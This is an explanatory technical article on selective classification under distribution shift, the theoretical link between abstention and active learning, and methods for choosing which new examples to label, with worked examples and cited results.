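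rejection on Q ≤ ε + statistical distance between P and Q

This is because we can draw a case from P and, with probability equal to the distance, replace it with another. With suitable replacements, the result is a draw from Q. The classifier abstains on this draw only if it would have abstained on the original case, which has probability at most ε, or if the case was replaced.

The bound is often useless for images. MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers are easy to tell apart, so the distance between those datasets is close to 1 and the bound allows abstention on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound for the region where P and Q overlap. For example, abstentions on inputs that are at most three times as common in the target data as in the source data make up at most 3ε of all target cases.

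### A threshold that the labels don't determine

Suppose the learner knows that inputs below some threshold t have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and all have label 0. The target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The source labels show only that t is above 0.5, or at least above the largest source example. Every input in the upper half has label 0 under some of the remaining thresholds and label 1 under others. If the learner answered 0 throughout the upper half and t was just above 0.5, half of its target answers would be wrong. Half would also be wrong if it answered 1 throughout and t was above 1. It must therefore abstain on the upper half, except for a small part that the tolerance ε allows.

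The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, because half of the target inputs lie above 0.5 and none of the source inputs do. The learner abstains on half of the target inputs, so this example matches the bound.

The learner can often do better than the bound. If the true threshold were 0.25, the source data would include both labels and locate the threshold closely. Every input above 0.5 would then have to be a 1, so the learner could answer the whole upper half correctly, even though the distance would still be 0.5. The learner can answer an input when the source labels determine its label, which they can do even for inputs far from the source data.

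### How Rejectron finds the cases to reject

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, looks for rival classifiers that fit the source labels equally well but give different answers on the target data:

1. Train a classifier that fits all the source labels, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with this classifier on every source example, find the one that disagrees with it on the most accepted target examples.
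3. If that rival disagrees on at most a share ε of the target examples, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.

In the threshold example, suppose training produces the threshold 0.7. A rival with a threshold of 1 also fits the source labels, and it disagrees on the 30% of target examples between 0.7 and 1, so Rejectron rejects that range. A rival with a threshold just above 0.5 then disagrees on the 20% between 0.5 and 0.7, and Rejectron rejects those too. Any rival that disagreed on much of the lower half would contradict a source label, so Rejectron stops.

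The proof relies on the true rule being a possible rival, since it belongs to the class and fits every source label. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted target examples, the true rule would disagree with it on every one of those errors, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a source example it was trained on, because every rival agrees with the classifier there. With enough examples, it will also reject few new source examples. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

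How many examples are enough depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For threshold rules d = 1. With n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target examples, Rejectron's error on Q is at most 2ε and its rejection on P at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

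For threshold rules and δ = 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee an error of at most 19% and a rejection rate of at most 9%. A million of each lower these limits to about 2% and 1%. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples under shift, compared with about ten times as many under the standard guarantee without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower improvement.

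The unlabelled target examples are essential, because a single mistake can recur many times in the target data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built a test set in which half of the images were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, misclassified the copies. When capital letters replaced the near-copies, its error rate was only 0.81%. A simplified relative of Rejectron worked on both test sets. It trained a second classifier to tell source images from target images and rejected those that looked clearly like target data. However, it needed a suitable cut-off, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true labels.

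Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the source data leave out a group of people. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might abstain far more often on dark-skinned people, which can be harmful in itself. They recommend collecting more representative data instead, or not using machine learning at all.

### Making the guarantee computable

Step 2 of Rejectron is hard to compute. To find a rival, Rejectron trains on an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each source example, labeled as the classifier labels it. The dataset also contains one copy of each accepted target example, with the opposite of the classifier's label. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the dataset has about a million rows. Usually no rule in the class fits them all, so Rejectron has to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. This is NP-hard even for very simple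 classes, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to exist.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this step with an easier one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by the classifier's answer, then finds and rejects regions within each part that contain many target examples and almost no source examples. Finding these regions requires only a "reliable" learner, which catches as many true cases as it can while avoiding nearly all false alarms. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, so a weaker learner would not be enough.

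Some simple classes still have no known efficient PQ learner. Conjunctions, such as "fever and cough and no rash", are easy to learn without shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them could also be used to learn DNFs efficiently, which are several conjunctions joined by "or". Leslie Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and it was still open in May 2026.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead let the learner reject the target dataset as a whole. If it accepts the dataset, its error there must be at most ε. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept with high probability. This choice is cruder, and they also assumed that the source inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. These two concessions allowed them to obtain efficient algorithms for several standard classes, including linear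 separators and decision trees.

One of their methods compares averages. It checks whether the means, the squares and other low-degree products of the input features have nearly the same averages in both datasets, and rejects the target data if they don't. Another method estimates a linear separator very precisely from the source labels and then counts the target cases on which the remaining candidates disagree. (The same region of disagreement is used in active learning, where each new label can shrink it.)

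A learner that compares averages can reject a whole dataset because of a tiny shift. For a standard Gaussian feature, the average fourth power is 3. If one target case in 10,000 has the value 20, it adds 16 to that average, even though the statistical distance is only about 0.0001. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by removing outliers. Its algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target data than on the source data. It rejects the cases where that polynomial is largest, since nearly all of them must be outliers, and repeats the search on the rest. This method can accept datasets with moderate shift, and it gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, again for well-behaved source data.

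"Efficient" has a theoretical meaning here. For linear separators that needn't fit the labels perfectly, the PQ learner's running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Other classes have much better running times. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time for DNFs over uniformly random bits to nearly that of learning them without shift.

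Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without the assumption about the source data, rejecting whole datasets is computationally as hard as rejecting single cases. The barrier for conjunctions then applies to linear separators under either approach, unless the learner can choose which cases to have labeled.

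With neural networks, Rejectron could reject nearly everything, because a large enough network can fit every source label and still disagree with the original classifier on almost every target case. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron's approach into a practical test called the Detectron. It trains new networks to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it on target data, while checking that they remain accurate on fresh source data. It then repeats the process with unseen source data in place of the target data. If the networks disagree with the original much more on the target data than on the unseen source data, the shift is probably harmful. The test can work with as few as ten target cases, but it doesn't limit the number of mistakes on the cases that the original model answers.

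### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the new one. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows the road but not how the driver moved the steering wheel. The goal is a learner that rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new environment, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

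If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead chooses a main policy and a small group of "validator" policies, all of which fit all the demonstrations. The system follows the main policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops.

A symmetry argument shows why a small group of validators is enough. Suppose that nine validators and the expert's policy were drawn at random from the same distribution over policies. Each of the ten would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the main policy, so the expert's policy would be strictly first at most one time in ten. A result from game theory shows that some way of choosing validators achieves the same limit against every possible expert, even though the expert's policy isn't a random draw. The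 number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task.

Stopping may not help if the car is already sliding off the road, so Goel, Pei and Wang also prove a guarantee for handing control to the expert. It compares how well the whole journey goes with how well it would have gone if the expert had driven throughout. They tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated lunar lander that had learned from 30 demonstrations without wind and then had to land in wind. With a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in wind. The method also used 30 recordings of the expert landing in wind, so someone must already be able to do the task in the new environment.

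### If the assumptions are false

All of the guarantees for classification weaken or fail if the labelling rule changes, as it does with the new laboratory instrument that adds 3 to every reading. A reading of 1.5 is equally common with the old and new instruments, so comparing unlabelled readings gives no reason to reject it. But 95% of people with that reading were ill when the old instrument was used, and 95% are healthy when the new one is. When the definition of high blood pressure changed in 2017, the statistical distance between the old and new inputs was 0, so a PQ learner trained on the old definition would have kept answering nearly every case by the old rule. Label shift, as in the dengue outbreak, also breaks the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same.

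The guarantee can also fail if the true rule lies outside the assumed class. In the version of the threshold example where the source labels change from 0 to 1 at 0.25, the learner answers 1 for every input in the upper half, because every threshold rule that fits the labels does so. If the true rule is instead an interval, with label 1 only between 0.25 and 0.75, the source labels still fit a threshold rule, but the learner gets a quarter of all target cases wrong and never abstains.

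In a milder failure, some rule in the class fits both datasets well but not perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if that rule's error may be as high as η on each dataset, no learner can guarantee that its error on the target data and its abstention rate on the source data are both below √(η/8). With η = 2%, that limit is 5%. The best known guarantees are much weaker. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each dataset, and the learner may abstain on 10% of source cases. The bound from Chandrasekaran and colleagues then allows an error of 21% on the target data, plus a small tolerance.

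A PQ learner cannot calculate even this bound from the data it receives, because the bound includes the best rule's error on the target data. Researchers also disagree about what to aim for when no rule fits perfectly. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for learners that accept or reject whole datasets. Meeting that standard would be at least as hard as learning from arbitrarily noisy labels without shift.

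## How is abstaining related to asking for labels in learning theory?

If labels contain no noise, a selective classifier that must never be wrong abstains on exactly the cases for which a cautious active learner requests labels. These are the cases that the labels collected so far leave undecided. Both pass these cases to a person, but only the active learner learns from the person's answers.

Two sets make this precise. Let F be the class of rules that the learner considers, and S the labelled examples it has so far. The version space V contains every rule in F that fits all the labels. The disagreement region DIS(V) contains every input on which at least two of those rules give different answers:

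V = {h in F : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in S}

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

If the true rule belongs to F, it fits every label and so belongs to V. Outside the disagreement region, all the rules in V agree, so their shared answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied a perfect selective classifier that answers outside the region and abstains inside it. A classifier that can't risk a mistake can't answer on any more inputs, because any answer inside the region would contradict some rule in V, which might be the true one.

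The matching active learner is CAL, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, set it out as follows:

1. Start with V = F and take cases one at a time from a stream.
2. If the new case lies in DIS(V), request its label and remove every rule from V that gets it wrong.
3. If it lies outside, request nothing, since the label is already certain.
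4. When the label budget runs out, return any rule that is left in V.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. After m random labels, the version space contains every threshold between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1. That gap is about 2/m wide on average, so a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε. An active learner with a large pool can instead request the label of an input in the middle of the gap, which halves the gap each time. This binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) labels, which theorists call an exponential saving. For an error of 1%, it takes about 7 labels instead of roughly 100, and for an error of one in a million, about 20 instead of roughly a million.

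In the earlier example of a shifted threshold, the source labels left the upper half of the target inputs undetermined. Six label queries would shrink the undetermined region from a width of 0.5 to 0.5/64, or about 0.0078, and the learner could then answer over 99% of target cases without a mistake.

CAL can't pick the midpoint because it takes cases in the order they arrive, but it still requests few labels. After m cases the gap is about 2/m wide, so the next case falls inside it with probability about 2/m. Adding these probabilities gives roughly 2 ln m requests. With the true threshold at 0.5, CAL requests an average of 14 labels in the first 1,000 cases and 27 in the first million.

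A perfect selective classifier trained on the same m cases would abstain on the same share, 2/m, of new cases. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) proves a general version of this link. CAL achieves an exponential saving in labels if and only if the classifier's abstention rate falls as fast as 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires noise-free labels, a true rule in F, and cases drawn independently from one distribution.

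### The disagreement coefficient

The abstention rate doesn't always fall that quickly. Suppose the rules are intervals, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, and the true interval covers 1% of the inputs. Until the learner gets its first label of 1, a short interval of 1s could lie almost anywhere, so the perfect selective classifier abstains on nearly every case and CAL requests nearly every label. Finding the first 1 takes 100 labels on average. After that, the learner only has to locate the two ends of the interval, which is about as easy as finding two thresholds.

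Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this difficulty. Let B(r) be the set of rules in F that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of cases. Then

θ(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(r))) ÷ r over all r > r₀

A small θ means that nearly correct rules can disagree only within a small region. For thresholds, the rules in B(r) have their thresholds within r of the true one, so they disagree on a region 2r wide, and θ = 2. For the interval that covers 1% of inputs, once r is just above 1%, B(r) includes short intervals anywhere in the range. The disagreement region is then the whole range, and θ is about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100.

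The coefficient depends on both the rules and the distribution of inputs. For linear separators through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, it is within a factor of 4 of π√k when r₀ is small. Wiener and colleagues proved that CAL still reduces the number of labels exponentially for linear separators on mixtures of Gaussians. Their proof uses the smallest number of labelled examples that would produce the same version space as the full set. For thresholds, two examples are enough, one on each side of the gap. CAL must always request at least that smallest number of labels, and the number can't differ from the disagreement coefficient by much more than a factor of the VC dimension.

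### If no rule fits every label

With noisy labels, one wrong label can remove the best rule in the class, f*, from the version space or leave the space empty. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2019) replaces the version space with a low-error set, which contains every rule whose error on the labelled sample is close to the lowest. The set allows enough slack that it very likely includes f*. The paper's selective classifier, ILESS, answers only where all the rules in the set agree.

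ILESS is "pointwise-competitive": with high probability, whenever it answers, it gives the same answer as f*. That answer can still be wrong, because f* has an error rate R(f*) of its own. With m labels, a class of VC dimension d and a failure probability of δ, the abstention rate is at most θ(R₀) × R₀, where

R₀ = 2R(f*) + 11A/m + 6√(A × R(f*)/m), with A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ))

For thresholds with R(f*) = 5% and δ = 5%, the limit is 56% with 10,000 labels and 23% with a million. It never falls below 20%.

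Some of this abstention is unavoidable. In an example from the paper, every true label is 0 and the class contains only two rules. If one rule wrongly assigns 1 to the lowest 5% of inputs and the other to the highest 5%, they are equally good. A pointwise-competitive classifier has to match both wherever it makes a prediction, so it abstains on the 10% of inputs where they disagree, however many labels it gets.

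Gelbhart and El-Yaniv proved that three properties are equivalent for any class with a finite VC dimension. Here the input distribution and f* are fixed, the bounds have to hold for every pattern of noise under which f* is still the best rule, and logarithmic factors are left out:

- Abstention: a pointwise-competitive classifier abstains on a share of about R(f*) + d/m of cases.
- Label requests: Active-ILESS, which requests labels where the low-error set disagrees, makes about R(f*) × m + d requests in m cases.
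- Disagreement: θ(r) grows no faster than a power of log(1/r) as r shrinks.

*Agnostic Selective Classification*, an earlier paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, bounded abstention under noise only by assuming a Bernstein condition. Roughly, this condition requires any rule with nearly the lowest error to agree with f* on nearly all inputs. The two equally good rules above violate the condition, and the 2019 proof doesn't need it.

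The term R(f*) × m limits how many labels active learning can save. To get within ε of the best rule's error, when ε is well below R(f*), Active-ILESS needs on the order of R(f*)²/ε² labels and a passive learner needs R(f*)/ε². With R(f*) = 5% and ε = 0.1%, that is 2,500 labels versus 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This twentyfold saving is useful, but it doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

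The equivalence also covers only learners that request every disputed label. Any pointwise-competitive classifier can be used to build an active learner, but only an active learner of this kind can be used to build a pointwise-competitive classifier. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014) showed that a learner allowed a small amount of error can skip some disputed cases and needs fewer labels. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv left open whether such learners have a corresponding kind of selective classifier.

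They also point out that extra labels help with novel cases but not with inherently ambiguous ones. Their active learner, which maps the noise and avoids it, learned faster on an artificial dataset but gave no improvement on a few real ones.

### Paying slightly less than a coin flip

Noise is most harmful when the two labels are almost equally likely. Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is 1 with a probability of either 50.1% or 49.9%. The standard error of an estimate from n labels is about 0.5/√n, so it takes a million labels to reduce it to 0.05 percentage points, half the gap between either probability and 50%. The number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the full gap. Active learning can't reduce this number, because there is only one input to choose. Matti Kääriäinen used this argument in 2006 to show that exponential savings in labels are impossible in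 general. He also proved that they can be impossible even without noise, if the true rule lies outside the class of rules the learner considers.

Bounded noise is less of a problem. If every label matches the best answer at least 75% of the time, for example, a binary search needs only a few extra labels at each step to remain reliable. For classes such as thresholds, active learning can then still use exponentially fewer labels than passive learning, provided that the class contains the best possible rule.

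Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, avoid the barrier by letting the final classifier abstain at a price of 1/2 − γ, slightly less than the average loss from a random guess. Its error is then

err_γ(h) = P(h answers and is wrong) + (1/2 − γ) × P(h abstains)

and its Chow's excess error is

err_γ(h) − err(h*)

where h* is the best classifier in the class and has to answer every case. With γ = 0.01, abstaining costs 0.49. In the example with one input, h* has an error of 0.499, so a classifier that abstains beats it without any labels.

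The same trick works whenever two classifiers disagree often but have nearly equal errors. Suppose each is wrong on 15% of cases, and they disagree on 20%. With two possible labels, exactly one of them is right on each disputed case, so each is wrong on half of these, or 10% of all cases. If each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, abstaining on the disputed cases replaces that 10% with 0.49 × 20% = 9.8%, which lowers the total from 15% to 14.8%. This works whether the errors come from noise or a missing true rule, so it avoids both of Kääriäinen's barriers.

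The algorithm works in rounds, doubling the number of unlabelled cases each time. It requests labels where the remaining classifiers disagree, and discards classifiers that make clearly more mistakes than the best one. Then it checks how often each pair of remaining classifiers disagrees. If every pair disagrees rarely, the disagreement region is small, at least when θ is small, and the search continues. If some pair still disagrees often, requesting more labels is not worthwhile, so the algorithm pairs the best classifier so far with one of the others and abstains where the two disagree.

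For any distribution of inputs and labels, the number of labels needed is at most a constant times

(d × θ(ε/γ) ÷ γ²) × log²(d/(γεδ))

This is an exponential saving in labels if θ stays bounded, but the factor 1/γ² can make the bound large. With γ = 0.01, that factor is 10,000, the same as 1/ε² at ε = 1%, so the bound shows no saving at that accuracy. At ε = 10⁻⁶, 1/ε² is a trillion, while the bound for thresholds is about 9 million before its constant factor.

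### An efficient version, and proper abstention

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm has to search the set of remaining classifiers, and in general nobody knows how to do that except by enumeration. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, replace the classifiers with functions that predict the probability of label 1. They assume that one of these functions gives the true probability for every input. Their algorithm fits the functions to the labels by least squares, which is easy for linear functions, for example. It then keeps every function that fits nearly as well as the best, without having to list them all. For each input, it computes the lowest and highest probability that these functions predict. With γ = 0.05, it would treat three inputs like this:

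| Range of predicted probabilities | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.47 to 0.53 | abstain, request no label |
| 0.58 to 0.90 | answer 1, request no label |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | request the label |

The algorithm abstains if the whole range lies between 1/2 − γ and 1/2 + γ, and answers if the range lies entirely on one side of 1/2. It requests a label only if neither applies. It therefore abstains on different inputs from those it requests labels for, whereas the two sets of inputs coincide when there is no noise. The bound on the number of labels resembles Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's, but uses a different disagreement coefficient. For linear functions, this coefficient is at most the number of features, whatever the distribution of inputs.

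The resulting classifier has what Zhu and Nowak call proper abstention, meaning that with high probability it abstains only on inputs whose true probability lies within γ of 1/2. People therefore don't waste time on easy cases. If every label matches the best answer at least 75% of the time and γ is below 0.25, the classifier never abstains. Under similar conditions, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy could prove only that abstentions are rare. If the classifier later has to answer every input, it can replace its abstentions with coin flips. Because of proper abstention, this raises its excess error by at most γ times the share of inputs whose true probability is within γ of 1/2.

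Abstaining also prevents noise-seeking, in which an active learner spends its budget on cases whose labels are close to coin flips. A learner that requests every uncertain label can never rule out that a case with a 50% chance of being positive really has a 50.01% chance, so it keeps asking. Zhu and Nowak proved that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every such learner has an excess error on the order of 1/B, while their algorithm reaches the much smaller target ε.

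These results don't guarantee high selective accuracy. If an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, Chow's rule sets the cut-off at only 51%. The 90% cut-off in the earlier review-cost example corresponds to γ = 0.4. The algorithm accepts that value, but if the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, it would answer without requesting a label, even though the answer might be only 55% likely to be right. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares the classifier with one that must always answer. Zhu and Nowak show that a comparison with the best abstaining classifier would bring back the 1/ε² barrier. The learner would have to determine whether a probability lies just above or just below the cut-off, which is as hard as telling 50.1% from 49.9%.

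### What carries over to shifted data

Most of these theorems assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Some of the theory still holds under covariate shift if the labels have no noise. As in PQ learning, source labels can determine the labels of some target cases if the true rule stays the same and belongs to F. CAL can then request labels for the target cases on which the remaining rules in F disagree, and the number of labels it needs depends on θ for the target inputs.

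When labels are noisy, the low-error set can fail because the best rule for the source data may do poorly on the target data, and source labels may have eliminated the rule that is best for the target. Zhu and Nowak avoid this by assuming that one of their functions gives the true label probabilities for every input. For a finite set of functions, a variant of their algorithm is guaranteed to limit both the total excess error and the number of label requests, even when an adversary picks each input after seeing what has happened so far. These guarantees hold under any change in the inputs, as long as the label probabilities for each input stay the same.

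All of these methods can fail when the labelling rule changes if they start from source labels. Suppose the source labels have located a threshold at 0.25, and the true threshold then moves to 0.6. The version space contains only thresholds near 0.25, which all agree on how to label points between 0.3 and 0.6, so CAL requests no labels there. About 35% of its answers are wrong as a result.

### Neural networks and version spaces

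Even without shift, a disagreement region is hard to compute for a neural network. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv describe a way to test one input at a time by finding the rule with the lowest error among those that give the input the opposite label. If that rule still belongs to the low-error set, the input is in the disagreement region. Doing this exactly is hard, and even an approximation would require retraining the network for every input in the pool. With a large network, nearly every input could also fall in the disagreement region, which is the same problem that Rejectron has.

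*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extended the results on abstention to neural networks and proved that they too can be trained with exponentially fewer labels. The algorithm in *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (2021) relies on a version space that is hard to search, so the experiments also used a simpler heuristic based on the theory. The heuristic did better than margin sampling, a strong standard method that requests labels for the cases closest to the decision boundary.

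In *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments*, Denis, Hebiri and colleagues (2022) propose a method that drops the version space and works with any classifier that produces a confidence score. They note that Zhu and Nowak neither tested their algorithm on data nor discussed how to choose γ. With a budget of N labels, the new method uses the first √N on random cases and trains a classifier. It then rejects a fixed share of inputs, the ones with the lowest confidence, and draws the next cases to label at random from this region. A classifier trained on those labels replaces the earlier one in the region, and the process repeats inside it until the budget runs out. The final classifier answers every input, so rejection only guides the labelling.

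Denis and colleagues proved that the method learns at the best possible rate when the classifier is a histogram, which divides the inputs into cells and predicts from the labels in each cell. The proof assumes that the distribution of inputs is known and that the probability of each label varies smoothly across inputs. The guarantee does not apply when a neural network replaces the histogram. Each new region lies inside the previous one, so if the classifier is confidently wrong about some inputs in an early round, later rounds never search them again.

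## Which examples from the new data should people label?

If people can label several hundred examples, a good default is to choose those where the model gives its two most likely answers nearly equal probability. With only a few labels per class, randomly chosen examples often work as well, and typical examples can work better. But most of the evidence is about accuracy, and a selection rule that raises accuracy can still leave the updated model assigning high probability to its wrong answers.

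### Three measures of uncertainty

Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the model's probabilities for one input, from highest to lowest. The three standard acquisition functions label different inputs first:

- Lowest confidence: those with the smallest p₁.
- Highest entropy: those with the largest −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes.
- Smallest margin: those with the smallest p₁ − p₂. (This margin compares probabilities, while the margin used earlier as a confidence score compares raw outputs.)

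The rules can disagree, as in these two predictions:

| Input | Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.15 |

Confidence and entropy both select example B, while the margin selects example A. For A, the model has almost ruled out one class, so a label would decide between the other two, which it considers about equally likely. For B, it is unsure about all three classes. With only two classes, all three rules rank examples in the same order.

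An ensemble of models offers another measure, which is how much its members disagree. If model j gives class k the probability pⱼₖ, and the average over all N models is p̄ₖ, then

disagreement = (1/N) × Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼₖ ln(pⱼₖ ÷ p̄ₖ)

Suppose one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 for each class, and the disagreement is 0.37. If both models had given 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be 0. A label shows which model is wrong in the first case, but may not help much in the second, where neither model favors a class. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) calculates this disagreement, often by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

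### Avoiding near-copies

The 50 most uncertain images may be 50 versions of the same blurry 7. The k-center method avoids this by ignoring uncertainty and choosing inputs that are far apart in the network's feature space. At each step it chooses the input farthest from its nearest labelled example. If the only labelled example is at 0 on a line and the pool has inputs at 1, 2, 9 and 10, it chooses 10 first and then 2. If the pool also had a damaged image at 50, it would choose that first.

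Two popular methods combine uncertainty and diversity. BADGE computes how the network's last layer would change if the model's own answer were the correct label. The change is larger when the model is less sure, and its direction depends on the input's features and the likely classes. BADGE then picks inputs one by one at random, favouring those whose changes differ most from those of the inputs already picked. CLUE groups inputs by their features, gives uncertain inputs more weight, and selects the input nearest to the centre of each group.

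### Accuracy against overconfidence

Labels for examples near the boundary between two classes help move that boundary. But a selective predictor answers the examples far from the boundary, and labels for the near ones provide little information about its mistakes there.

In the earlier example of the laboratory whose new instrument adds 3 to every reading, the old model is least confident about readings near 0. Since 99.8% of the people who now have a reading of 0 are healthy, a batch of labels there would push the boundary up. But the batch would include hardly any readings near 2, where the model classifies healthy people as ill with 0.98 confidence. Later rounds would reach those readings as the boundary moved. Spreading the labels over the whole range would find these mistakes in the first round. That is easy with one measurement, but images vary in so many ways that 100 widely spread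 examples leave few near any particular boundary. The retrained model may then have suitably low confidence but not be very accurate.

A misleading feature can also cause an uncertainty rule to miss mistakes. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that has mostly seen water birds on water and land birds on land. It learns to recognise the background, so it confidently classifies a water bird on land as a land bird, and an uncertainty rule never selects the image whose label would correct it. The paper's method uses metadata, such as the country where each photograph was taken. It averages the model's entropy over all the images from each country, then requests labels from the countries with the highest averages. Compared with standard methods, this improved accuracy on the group of images that the model classified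 least accurately. The metadata must be related to the shift, however. If two countries had the same mix of birds and backgrounds, distinguishing between them would not help.

Chen and colleagues tested the conflict between accuracy and overconfidence on the shift from MNIST to SVHN. They updated a single network with 100 labels, used softmax confidence as the score, and averaged the results over three runs.

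| Selection rule | Accuracy | Overconfidence ratio | AUACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 45.29% | 16.91% | 0.641 |
| Highest entropy | 45.78% | 36.84% | 0.659 |
| Smallest margin | 58.10% | 13.18% | 0.768 |
| k-center | 32.68% | 0.04% | 0.488 |
| CLUE | 55.22% | 9.47% | 0.732 |
| BADGE | 56.55% | 8.37% | 0.761 |

The paper defines the overconfidence ratio as "the ratio of mis-classified unlabeled test inputs that have confidence ≥ 1". Since confidence can't exceed 1, this counts mistakes made with a confidence of exactly 1. Softmax never reaches 1 in theory, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 once the top raw output is about 17 higher than the others. It is unclear from the definition whether the ratio is a share of all the unlabelled images or only of the misclassified ones. Margin sampling leaves about 3,400 such mistakes under the first reading and about 1,400 under the second,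 while k-center leaves at most about ten under either.

No threshold can remove these mistakes, because a model that abstains at a confidence of 1 abstains on everything. This probably explains why coverage at 90% accuracy was 0% for every rule in the table except k-center, which reached 2.5%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Chen and colleagues don't report an overconfidence ratio for labeling randomly chosen examples, which also gave 0% coverage at 90% accuracy. Training on so few examples may produce overconfidence however people choose them. The figure for entropy is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

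Overconfidence also did less harm than low accuracy. Margin sampling had the best AUACC of the six rules, and k-center had by far the worst. With 1,000 labels, coverage at 90% accuracy was 82% for margin sampling, 76% for random selection and 39% for k-center. So there is little reason to give up margin sampling to avoid overconfidence. ASPEST still selects by margin but changes the training to reduce overconfidence.

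### Starting with very few labels

Active learning often does no better than random selection when it starts with very few labels, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argued in *Active Learning on a Budget* that small and large labeling budgets call for opposite strategies.

They imagined a task with an easy region and a hard one, each learned separately. In one of their examples, the easy region contains 80% of cases, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

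0.8 × e^(−m₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × m₂)

At the start, an extra label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region. If people label random cases, so that 80% of the labels fall in the easy region, the two rates become equal after about 4.7 labels. After ten labels, an extra one in the hard region reduces the error about 60 times as fast as one in the easy region. This artificial example illustrates why a learner should begin with common, easy cases and then move on to hard ones.

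TypiClust, a method for small budgets, first learns features from the unlabelled pool. It then divides the pool into clusters and selects the most typical example in each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. An example is typical if it is close to its 20 nearest neighbours on average. In tests on several image datasets with between one and ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection, while the usual methods, including margin, k-center and BADGE, did no better than random selection. With larger budgets, uncertainty-based methods overtook TypiClust.

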